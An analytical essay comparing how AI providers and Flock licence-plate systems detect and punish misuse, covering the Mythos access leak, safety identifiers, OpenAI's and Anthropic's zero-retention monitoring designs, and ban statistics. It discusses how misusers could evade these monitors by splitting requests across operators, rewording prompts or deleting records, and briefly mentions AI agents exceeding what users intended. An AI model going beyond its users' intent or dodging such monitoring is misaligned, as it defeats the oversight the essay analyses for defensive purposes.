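*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. If so, the access had lasted two weeks by then. Soon afterwards, the technology news site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

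Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation by early December. Its September report covers the period of the incident but includes no case of misuse involving Mythos Preview. That is consistent with the reports that the group did no hacking, but the omission is weak evidence because Anthropic chose which cases to include.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor that tested models, so stricter checks at the approved companies might not have helped. Misuse may also be hard to spot on a tester's account, since testers are supposed to send varied and unusual requests.

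At least one criminal has tried a similar route. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its keys and used the same technique on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed every time.

### How safety identifiers work

Safety identifiers are meant for a more ordinary problem, in which an honest software firm has thousands of customers and one of them misuses the model. The firm knows which customer sent each request, and the identifier passes some of that knowledge to the provider:

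1. The firm takes the customer's email address, username or internal customer number and puts it through a hash function. This calculation always turns the same input into the same string of characters, and nobody can run it backwards.
2. The firm attaches the string to each of the customer's requests. OpenAI suggests using a session ID for visitors who have not logged in.
3. The provider groups the requests that have the same label. It might learn that one person sent 40 prompts about malware last week, but the label does not reveal who.
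4. If the provider finds a violation, it can act against the label and notify the firm, which can look up the customer.

The hash hides only the name or address. The provider still receives the prompt in readable form, so a customer who pastes in a signed letter may reveal their identity. If the hash is an ordinary one, someone with a list of email addresses can also hash each one and look for a match. A random ID prevents such matching, provided the firm keeps the list linking IDs to customers private.

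A label can also pass through an intermediary such as Vercel, whose gateway lets firms reach models from several providers through one connection. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards the firm's label to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and the label stays the same if a request moves from one provider to another. But Vercel passes on whatever value the firm chose, so using the gateway does not make the label any more reliable.

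### When one user can cost everyone access

Firms can choose whether to give each user a label, called a safety identifier. If they do, and a user's suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds OpenAI's threshold, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without these labels, all of a firm's customers look like one account, so OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation from the affected models, and thousands of customers could lose the service because of one person's activity.

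The process is similar for operators with zero data retention. OpenAI may also block individual requests from these operators as they arrive, even partway through an answer.

OpenAI has separate checks for dangerous biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If the organisation labels each user's requests, OpenAI can act against a single user. It may first delay the user's answer while it runs extra checks, and it blocks the label if it is highly confident that the user has broken its policy. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

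OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual label. A firm could give a wrongly blocked customer a new label, but it could do the same for a guilty customer who pays well. Either customer would look like a new user to OpenAI.

The scheme therefore relies on the operator's honesty. A reseller that wants to protect its customers can send labels that do not match real people. An honest but careless firm can also undermine the scheme by letting a blocked customer sign up again with another email address. OpenAI asks firms to prevent this, but it cannot see their sign-up records. Labels help most with firms that would probably have cooperated anyway, although that may well be most firms.

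A label also omits facts that a provider may suddenly need. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, CyberScoop reported. Negotiations with the government lasted 18 days. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators warned that such disruptions could discourage customers from relying on American models for critical work.

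Safety identifiers would not have solved this problem, because a scrambled email address doesn't reveal a user's nationality. Anthropic would have needed its operators to check their users' passports and report the results truthfully. That might have kept the models running for most people, but operators would have had to collect sensitive documents from millions of them in case a government asked.

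### Short-lived keys, address lists and multi-factor login

Other controls make it harder for the wrong person to get control of an account. A *short-lived key* stops working after a set time. For its live voice services, OpenAI lets a firm's server issue short-lived keys and tie each one to a safety identifier. If a thief copies a key from a customer's phone, it soon expires, and the identifier shows which customer had it.

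An *address allowlist* lists the internet addresses from which a system will accept requests. OpenAI tells approved customers to set one up before they use GPT-6 Cyber. The table compares both with multi-factor login, which Flock now requires.

| How the account ends up serving someone else | Multi-factor login | Short-lived key | Address allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone borrows a password | Usually stops it, unless the owner approves the login | Does not apply | Stops use from outside the listed network |
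| A former employee's account stays open | Stops it only if the second proof no longer works | Limits a program's access if nobody renews the key | Stops use from outside the listed network |
| A thief copies an API key | Does not apply, since a program is using the key | Limits how long the theft is useful | Stops use from outside the listed network |
| An officer runs a search as a favour | No effect | No effect | No effect |
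| The account holder resells access | No effect | No effect, since the reseller can renew the key | Little effect, since requests can pass through the reseller's own address |

An allowlist might have stopped the attacker who used one stolen key for three weeks. A key that expired each day would have forced the attacker to steal a new one about 20 times. But Anthropic describes malicious software that makes this possible by staying on a victim's computer and sending the attacker each new login as it appears. The owner then has to find and remove the software, because replacing the key will not be enough.

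Allowlists suit a software firm that sends all its requests from a few servers, but they are awkward for police officers, who may search from patrol cars, phones and other departments' offices. An allowlist also accepts requests from anyone inside the approved network. If the Mythos group worked through the contractor's own systems, as Anthropic's statement suggests, a list that included those systems might have let the group in.

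Multi-factor login would probably have made it harder for the federal agent to use the Palos Heights password without the officer's knowledge, but it would not have stopped the thousands of searches that officers knowingly ran for others. The controls in the table work against thieves and former employees but do little when the account holder is willing to help.

### How to find out who is really there

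Accounts left open after their owners leave are the easiest part of the problem to measure. An auditor could choose 500 of Flock's active accounts at random and ask each department whether the account's owner still works there. If 1% of accounts belonged to people who had left, the sample would include about five of them and would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The auditor should check the answers against personnel records, since the person who answers may be the one who forgot to close the account.

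To measure how quickly companies notice key theft, an operator could create decoy keys that none of its programs use. Any request with such a key would be unauthorised. With the provider's agreement, testers could expose some decoys in places where firms accidentally leave real keys, after restricting what the decoys can access so that a thief could do no damage. The provider and the operator would then record how long each took to notice. For real thefts, providers could publish the typical time between the first unauthorised request and the day the key stopped working.

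Testers could check safety identifiers by signing up as two customers of the same software firm and sending harmless messages that the provider expects. The provider would check whether the messages arrived with two different identifiers, and whether each identifier stayed the same the next day. It could then block one identifier and see how easily that tester got back in. Firms that volunteer are likely to be the careful ones, so the provider would learn more if it made random tests a condition of access.

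Detecting searches done as favours requires evidence from the person who asked for them. An inspector with access to a federal office's messages could list its requests to local police for licence plate searches, then look for those searches in Flock's logs. If the office made 50 requests and the logs identified only ten as federal, the 4,000 searches that journalists found would more likely be a small part of the total.

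Anthropic could answer most of the open questions about the Mythos incident by publishing the dates when the group gained access, when the company noticed and when the access ended. If Anthropic first learned of the group from a journalist, its monitoring missed two weeks of use by people the company had never approved.

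## Does detecting misuse require pooling every operator's records?

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some misuse shows only when someone looks at many requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network engineer might ask either question, but together they may point to an attack.

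In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who must hold the records. Anthropic, which had required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June, defended the rule as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI replied, in effect, that software could find the same patterns while the customer kept the text. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic wanted to hold enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the content with the customer.

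Two weeks later Anthropic announced a design that also leaves the text with the customer. The companies' approaches are now much closer, but it is still uncertain how much a provider can learn this way, and whether anyone can detect a pattern that spans several operators.

### How weak signs add up

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change an estimate, in this case the odds that a user is misusing the model. Each suspicious event multiplies those odds by how many times more likely a misuser is to produce it than an honest user.

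Suppose the odds of misuse start at 1 to 100,000 and each suspicious event is three times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. After *n* events, the odds are 3ⁿ to 100,000, and the probability of misuse is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 100,000).

| Suspicious events | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 to 100,000 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 100,000 | 37% |
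| 15 | About 143 to 1 | 99% |

Ten events would justify an investigation, although the user would still probably be innocent. If the user splits them between two software firms, each firm sees five and calculates a probability of about 1 in 400. If each event happens at a different firm, none of the firms has much reason to investigate.

The multiplication assumes that the events are independent, meaning that once we know whether a user is honest, one suspicious event doesn't change the chance of another. Honest work often breaks this assumption. An engineer repairing a company's remote login system may ask ten alarming questions in an afternoon, all for the same innocent reason. Suppose the first question still triples the odds, but each later one raises them by only half because the first made it predictable. Ten questions then give a probability of about 0.12%, which software that assumed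 independence would overstate by a factor of roughly 300.

The formula can also underestimate the evidence. Houze's two questions may be far more revealing as a pair than the ninefold increase it would give them. The formula also ignores harmless requests, and a security tester will eventually produce ten suspicious events just by working a lot.

Because requests are not independent, a provider may need to store their text instead of scoring each request, deleting the text and keeping one running total per user. The software may need to reread earlier text to tell ten steps of an attack from ten questions about one repair. Stored text also lets a provider look for an attack technique it has only just learned about, while an old score reflects only what the classifier could recognise at the time.

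### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began introducing it in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective, a consultancy, describes how the system stores data for operators with zero data retention. Together with OpenAI's own preview, its account gives these steps:

1. OpenAI's existing automated checks examine each request on its own.
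2. If a classifier refers an interaction for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the operator's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The operator must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy of it.
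5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
6. If they find a risk, the operator gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

OpenAI may act against the operator based on that limited signal. The operator can check the alert against its own records and appeal, and can choose whether to share the text with OpenAI to support its case. That choice could be unpleasant for a law firm, because the best evidence of its innocence may be a client's confidential document.

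As with the flagged traffic that Amazon stores, the classifier may miss an attack made of harmless-looking steps. Detection then depends on the sample. Suppose the sampling rule selects 1% of interactions at random. A 20-step attack would have an 18% chance of having at least one step recorded, but less than a 2% chance of having the two or more needed to show a pattern. A higher sampling rate would help, but the operator would have to store more of its customers' text.

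In another version, called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI stores the records itself. It can move particular customers to this version by giving them written notice and then withdrawing zero data retention for a model. OpenAI then keeps their content in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. In all versions, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for people to review and report.

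### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after designing it with more than 100 customers. The system was in public beta by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

This system transfers prompts and answers to storage in the operator's own cloud account. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the transfer is complete. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic, considering new requests alongside recent ones. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

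When the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The operator's security team can load the alert into its existing alert software, then look up the conversations in its own storage. Pogorelec's example of what this might catch is an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

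On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Anthropic has promised support for Microsoft's platform. Anthropic lets operators choose separately whether to store the data themselves, control the encryption keys and have fully automated review, so operators' protections may differ.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
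|---|---|---|
| Content stored | Flagged or sampled interactions | Apparently all the traffic under monitoring |
| Place | The operator's storage, or OpenAI's in one version | The operator's cloud account |
| Keys | The operator can hold keys that OpenAI needs to decrypt a record | The operator can hold the keys |
| Software that reads the content | OpenAI's | Anthropic's, or the cloud company's |
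| Full alert goes to | The operator | The operator |
| Provider learns | Category and severity | Unclear |
| Appeals | The operator can appeal and may share content | Anthropic's announcement describes no procedure |

If Anthropic's software covers all traffic, it should be better at finding attacks whose individual steps look harmless. But the operator would also have a larger store of sensitive text to protect.

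### What the software can read

In both designs, the provider's employees cannot read the text, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software cannot scan encrypted data without decrypting it first, whether the provider or the customer stores it. According to Sholto Douglas, who works on Anthropic's technical staff, the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you". An operator that holds its own encryption keys must therefore let that software use them and trust it to report no more than it should.

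Hardware can reduce the need for trust. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, while a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer, also keeps data encrypted while a program works on it. It is meant to keep out even a provider with full control of the server, as the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains. With a related technique, remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which program is running, which the operator can check before releasing a key.

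Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that works on such methods, argues that they give stronger guarantees than a written policy because others can audit them. But in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are especially difficult because a provider needs to change its detection software whenever attackers find a new method, and each change produces a program that the operator has not checked. If the operator approves updates automatically, a bad update could start sending out text. If it spends a week inspecting each one, the old software will not recognise the new attacks during that week.

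In early September, neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff could not, published its criteria for flagging something as unsafe, or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper and a guide for operators, but there still seem to be no public figures on how many multi-step attacks either system detects. Gogia thought such a system was entirely feasible but difficult to verify. An operator can confirm that records arrive in its storage, but it cannot easily confirm that the software would recognise an attack.

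It is also unclear whether a court could order the records to be handed over. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect operators with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. With the new systems, some of those operators will have up to 30 days of records in their own accounts. Neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could demand those records.

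### When the operator is the abuser

Sending alerts to the operator works well if the operator is a victim. When a thief uses a stolen API key, the operator's engineers can check whether any of their own programs made the requests, while the provider has to guess. A bank can also question an employee whose account triggered an alert.

But somebody has to read the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security teams that staffing the queue was now their job. Flock's experience is discouraging, since most police departments left its free alerts switched off for months. An AI operator may also have less time to respond. In one intrusion Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so an alert left unread over a weekend would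 be too late to stop them.

If the firm's own managers are behind the misuse, they can learn from an alert that it has been detected. They can then slow down, reword their requests or move to another account. There was a similar problem in Braselton, where the accused was the police chief.

OpenAI's design provides some protection because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert. If one firm produces severe alerts week after week, OpenAI can act even if the firm never reports anything. It can also impose Safety Retention on a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

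However, OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing first, and the change appears to cover only later requests. A guilty operator could stop the misuse on that account, and OpenAI's investigators would have none of the earlier text unless the operator gave it to them.

The operator also controls the storage, so it could delete incriminating records early. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing, and OpenAI could treat the deletion as suspicious, but it could not recover the record's contents.

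Anthropic's software sends flags directly to the customer, and Pogorelec reports that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it receives a copy of each flag or a count of flags per customer. If it receives neither, a dishonest operator could ignore every Safety Case, and Anthropic would have to rely on the classifiers that check single requests, on unusual account activity and on reports from victims.

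Human review may be allowed in some cases. Anthropic's announcement quotes a group whose members helped decide how the system would work inside large banks, including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but Anthropic did not list those conditions.

Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should exclude many criminals. A major bank is unlikely to be a front for a hacking group. But a small software firm could pass the checks and later start reselling access, and the alerts would go to its owner.

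### Misuse spread over several operators

A provider can find one user's pattern of misuse within a single operator without a central archive, because the software can read that operator's own records. A campaign that uses several operators is harder to detect, because no single set of records contains all of it.

OpenAI mentions people who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks its system should address, and Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts". A large operator may have thousands of accounts, so either company could do this without comparing one operator's records with another's. Neither company said in its announcement whether its software would compare records across operators.

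Some customers might object to pooling records. Cognition, which sells AI agents that write software, welcomed Anthropic's system because "customer data and identities never leave our side". If an attacker has one account with Cognition and another with a rival, that restriction makes it harder to discover that both accounts belong to the same person.

OpenAI could compare the limited signals it receives. Suppose an attacker triggers the same category of alert at 30 firms in one week. If 2,000 firms normally produce that alert each week, another 30 would hardly stand out. OpenAI would need a way to connect the 30 alerts, and safety identifiers could do this if every firm scrambled its users' email addresses in the same way. The identifiers wouldn't match if firms used random labels instead, or if the attacker signed up with a different address at each firm.

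Operators could also send the provider fingerprints of suspicious prompts, like those that Have I Been Flocked? uses to match log entries. Ordinary fingerprints would not catch someone who keeps rewording a request until it works. Fingerprints that stay similar when the wording is similar would catch this, but they would also reveal more about the confidential text. The provider could limit the loss of privacy by collecting fingerprints only for the most serious categories of alert.

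The provider may not receive all the fingerprints, though, because Amazon and Google run Anthropic's safeguards on some of their own services. The three companies would have to share signals to connect the parts of a campaign spread across their services.

Detecting misuse does not always require pooling the text of the records, but detecting it across operators requires pooling some data. Scores take up the least space and reveal the least, but they are the weakest evidence, because reviewers cannot tell from a score whether ten suspicious events had one innocent explanation.

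### What provider monitoring has found

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the misuse it detects. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

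Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Over the year, attackers used AI less for phishing and more for work inside a victim's systems.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score. In the first six months, 33% scored medium or higher, rising to 56% in the second. Anthropic argues that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and the increase is consistent with that. But the 832 accounts were only the banned ones for which it had enough detail to assess the techniques. If its investigators got better at documenting serious attacks, or spent more of their time on them, the share scoring medium or higher would have risen even if attackers had not changed.

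The study also contains some evidence for looking at requests together. The number of techniques attackers used was a poor guide to their skill, as the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30, comparable to many medium-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It was dangerous because the AI connected the steps and carried them out with little human help. Software that only counted suspicious requests might have ranked it too low.

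Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse has a wider scope, covering activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to register internet domains, set up servers for phishing emails and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Registering a domain is ordinary, so an investigator would need to see the group's other requests to recognise what the domain was for.

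Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they "aren't typical misuse". They are useful for learning what attackers do, but they don't provide a detection rate, the share of misusers who were caught, because nobody knows how many misusers there were. If 1,000 accounts had misused Claude for cyberattacks during the year of the earlier study, the 832 caught would have been 83% of them, but if 100,000 had, it would have been less than 1%. Even the number caught is unclear, since the 832 were a subset of the bans.

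The September report does not show that the 30-day rule works. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes involved the Fable or Mythos models, whose traffic Anthropic had begun to retain. The rule might have discouraged attackers, but so might those models' stronger classifiers, and Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended. The report would also omit any attackers who went unnoticed.

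### Comparing the designs on the same attacks

Anthropic could begin with attack campaigns it has already confirmed. Where it still has the flagged text, it could divide each campaign's records by operator and run its detection software on each part separately. If the software finds 90 of 100 campaigns in the pooled records and 85 in the divided records, pooling adds little. If it finds only 40 in the divided records, the case for pooling is much stronger. This test would take little work, but it would cover only campaigns that Anthropic had caught, which may have been easier to find.

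Staged attacks would avoid that problem. With permission, testers could use accounts at several operators to attack computers set up for the purpose. They could then send copies of the same traffic through a pooled system, OpenAI's design and Anthropic's design. Some attacks should use a single operator, and others should use ten. In a third group, an operator's managers should act as the attackers and ignore every alert, to test whether the provider ever notices.

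The testers would need to record false alarms as well as detections, since a system can catch every attack by flagging everyone. They would also need many attacks. If one design detects 80 out of 100 and another detects 75 out of a separate 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attacks for each design, the same five-point gap would probably be real.

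## Who can make an operator act on a finding?

An alert stops misuse only if someone then closes the account, disciplines the user or brings in a prosecutor. In Akron, Ohio, an officer kept searching Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy. He did so again while suspended over sexual assault allegations, according to the Institute for Justice. The department had taken him off duty twice without closing his Flock account. It has since fired him, and he faces a criminal investigation over the searches.

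A police department can dismiss an officer, a provider can lock an account, a prosecutor can bring charges and a city council can end a contract, but any of them can also decide to do nothing.

### Similar searches, different penalties

The Institute for Justice's list had grown to 279 incidents by early December 2026. It includes three officers who allegedly made almost the same number of improper searches, and others whose cases ended very differently.

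| Place | Alleged searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Joliet, Illinois | 153 for a female officer | Dismissal and criminal charges |
| Deer Park, Texas | 165 for one plate | Ten-day suspension and reassignment |
| Mauldin, South Carolina | 166 for a former partner | Dismissal |
| Savannah, Georgia | 400 for an ex-girlfriend and another person | Dismissal and criminal charges |
| Jerome County, Idaho | Hundreds for the sheriff's wife | No charges, but the sheriff left office early |

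The comparison is rough because such short summaries omit an officer's record and what the officer did with the search results. Still, the number of searches doesn't determine the penalty.

The harm doesn't seem to determine the penalty either. Police in Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three employees over searches that included their own plates, according to a police statement in The Citizen's *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (2026). Police in Revere, Massachusetts, temporarily suspended an officer for tracking his former girlfriend. Denver gave reprimands to most of the 25 officers it punished for database misuse in the decade before 2016.

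State law explains some of the differences. The Washington Post reported that at least eight states had made misuse of plate readers a crime by August 2026. Georgia classes it as a misdemeanour "of a high and aggravated nature". Prosecutors there can add a felony charge of violating the oath of office, as they did against a Habersham County deputy, according to Croft. Putman (2026) reported in *5 Ga. officers fired, charged after alleged misuse of LPR system* that the five officers Albany's police fired in July also all faced charges.

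Idaho had no such offence. Its attorney general, Raúl Labrador, wrote in February 2026 that his office couldn't prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the Jerome County sheriff had committed a crime. He told The Washington Post that he was working with legislators to close the "gap in the law". A specific offence might not have led to a conviction, since the sheriff maintained that he was testing the system, but it would have let a prosecutor put that claim before a jury.

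Prosecutors elsewhere use general laws on stalking, computer crime or official misconduct, and the results vary widely. In California, a jury convicted a former deputy on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to data, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. A Florida officer who pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers got five years' probation and a $618 fine. Such laws can also require more proof. The indictment of a Texas officer, who faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches, alleges that he intended to gain a benefit or to harm or defraud someone.

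Some serious cases never reach a court. A San Jose officer used his own phone to find a car in Flock and sent its location to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect, who then tracked down his accuser. The department fired the officer (Putman, 2026, *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*). The Institute for Justice lists no criminal charge against him. California prosecutors have charged other officers over database misuse, so the lack of a listed charge may be due to the evidence or the prosecutor's priorities rather than a gap in the law.

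Uneven penalties are unfair, but they may matter less for deterrence than whether anyone responds. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that officers are deterred by the certainty of review, not by the severity of the punishment. The hospital trial in which a warning e-mail was followed by far fewer repeat offences is consistent with this. A department could reasonably reprimand an officer who looked up a celebrity, provided it did so every time. But a reprimand is not enough for an officer who has tracked a former partner for months, because that officer is a danger to her and would keep a badge and possibly a login.

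### When the suspect runs the department

In August 2026, the police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned after allegedly using Flock to track his former wife while she was asking a court to protect her from him. According to the Institute for Justice, he also allegedly told other officers to track her. The deputy chief resigned too, after allegedly using the cameras to stalk the same woman. If Flock's software had flagged the searches, the alert would probably have gone to one of these two men or to someone who worked for them.

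A town council can usually dismiss a police chief, but it may be the last to learn of his misconduct. Five days before state investigators announced the arrest of Michael Steffman, Braselton's chief, the town posted a photograph of him with the mayor and council to celebrate his 20 years of service. The case moved forward only after a judge, who had denied his former girlfriend a restraining order, suggested that she complain to the county sheriff.

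Voters elect most American sheriffs, so those sheriffs have no superior who can fire them. The sheriff in Idaho resigned more than two years before his term ended, but nobody forced him to. His successor asked The Washington Post what would deter others if the sheriff who misused the system "didn't get in trouble".

Lower ranks can also have conflicts of interest. In Milwaukee, the police assigned an internal affairs detective to investigate an officer's misuse of Flock. Prosecutors later charged the detective with misconduct, alleging improper Flock searches and the use of a GPS tracker on someone's car.

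Some states have a body outside the police department that can act. In Kansas, the agency that certifies police officers alleged that a chief had tracked his former partner through Flock and crept up on her while she was with another man. The allegations led to his firing. But such an agency can act only if it hears about the case. Flock could send any alert about a chief or an administrator to a state investigator as well as to the department, so that chiefs and administrators could no longer clear themselves.

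### Little Rock's audit findings

A department's response is hard to judge from outside. Police in Little Rock, Arkansas, for example, fired an officer in 2026 after an audit found that he had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days, according to the Institute for Justice. The penalty was severe compared with the ten-day suspension in Deer Park for 165 searches.

The same list has an October entry for three more Little Rock officers whom the department suspended with pay. It omits their names and the allegations against them. Departments normally use paid suspension while they investigate, so it does not show that the department was lenient. But residents cannot tell whether the department is holding these officers to the same standard as the first officer without knowing what they did.

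The City of Little Rock had considered a partial remedy before these cases. In December 2025 its board received a draft of *An Ordinance to Establish Transparency and Reporting Requirements for Police Technology*. The city wrote in an accompanying paper that the police would have to prepare an annual technology report and support public information sessions, and that existing policy already required reporting and oversight. An annual report would be more useful for this purpose if it gave the number of improper searches, the penalty in each case and the time the department took to decide.

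The board also controls the money. The City of Little Rock's *Board of Directors Communication* (2025) proposed renewing the Flock subscription for two one-year terms at $345,000 a year. The board could make payment for the next term conditional on such a report. Flock also has a reason to be careful about suspending the customer, because it could lose that revenue.

Firing an officer may not end the risk, because another department can hire him and give him a new login. A former officer in Emerson, Georgia, faces charges after allegedly misusing Flock at two departments. A state can prevent this by decertifying an officer, which bars him from police work in that state. In June 2026, Arkansas's standards commission decertified at least three officers but refused requests to decertify at least two others, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety (2026). These cases may not have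 involved plate readers, but they suggest that the commission makes its own decisions.

### What a provider can switch off

The mildest action a provider can take is to lock a single user's account, as Flock plans to do automatically. Even this can hurt an innocent person. Police in Surprise, Arizona, took an officer off full duty after an audit appeared to show repeated searches for one vehicle. The officer had been opening the system through a browser bookmark, which made it look as if the search was being repeated each time, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*. The department cleared the officer, but it had already told the public about the anomaly. Locking the account without announcing it would have protected drivers just as well while someone checked.

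Suspending a whole police department is much harsher. Flock's terms have allowed it on reasonable suspicion since August 2026, but Langley's announcement that month described automatic locks only for individual users. He wrote that the system detected over 20,000 stolen cars and over 1,000 missing people in July. With about 7,000 police customers, that averages roughly three stolen cars per department and one missing person for every seven departments that month. A month's suspension would therefore do real harm in an average department's area and much more in a big city. These are Flock's own figures, and police might have found some of the cars and people without the system.

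Flock could reduce the harm from a suspension by blocking only the department's searches and leaving its cameras available to others. It could also let a neighbouring force run urgent searches for the suspended department, with one of the neighbouring force's officers checking each search. Either option would be better than a total shutdown, but would help only if Flock were willing to use it against a paying customer.

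Departments sometimes respond to one case by restricting their own officers who weren't involved. Milwaukee's police revoked most officers' access to Flock, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Gwinnett County, Georgia, changed how its officers get access after three of them were arrested, according to CBS News' *3 Gwinnett County police officers fired, arrested in investigation*. Such restrictions are unfair as a punishment for officers who did nothing wrong, but they make more sense as a correction if many of those officers never needed the access.

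An AI company that suspends an operator can cut off thousands of that operator's customers, especially if requests carry no safety identifiers. Banning an account is easier, and AI companies ban far more accounts than any police department does.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic reports its bans every six months. The earlier figures in the table come from its January update (Anthropic, 2026), and the later ones from its July update (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

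| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting its mistakes.

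The figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, about 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes, or 0.4%. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million were mistakes, or 10.6%. Innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, which suggests a rate below 10.6%. But some innocent users will open an account with a competitor instead of appealing, and Anthropic's reviewers may reject appeals that deserve to succeed. A successful appeal might also reflect leniency, and some appeals may concern bans from the previous six months.

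Anthropic does not break down its total of banned accounts by reason. It can ban a user for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for using Claude from an unsupported country, so a ban for writing malware counts the same as a ban for logging in from an unsupported country. It also does not separate personal accounts from those of organisations. Banning one software firm might affect 10,000 people but add only one to the total, while banning a reseller with 5,000 fake accounts might add 5,000.

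The update also omits how long users waited for a decision. A firm's product may not work during that wait, and a mistaken ban that lasts two months rather than two hours could ruin a small company. The figures cover only bans, so readers can't tell how often Anthropic warned or temporarily suspended an operator instead.

### Cancelling the contract

When neither the department nor the provider acts, outsiders can put pressure on them. The Institute for Justice lists at least ten cases in which journalists found the suspicious searches or a department acted after journalists asked about them. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry. It determined that he had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, though she told investigators that she had known about the searches.

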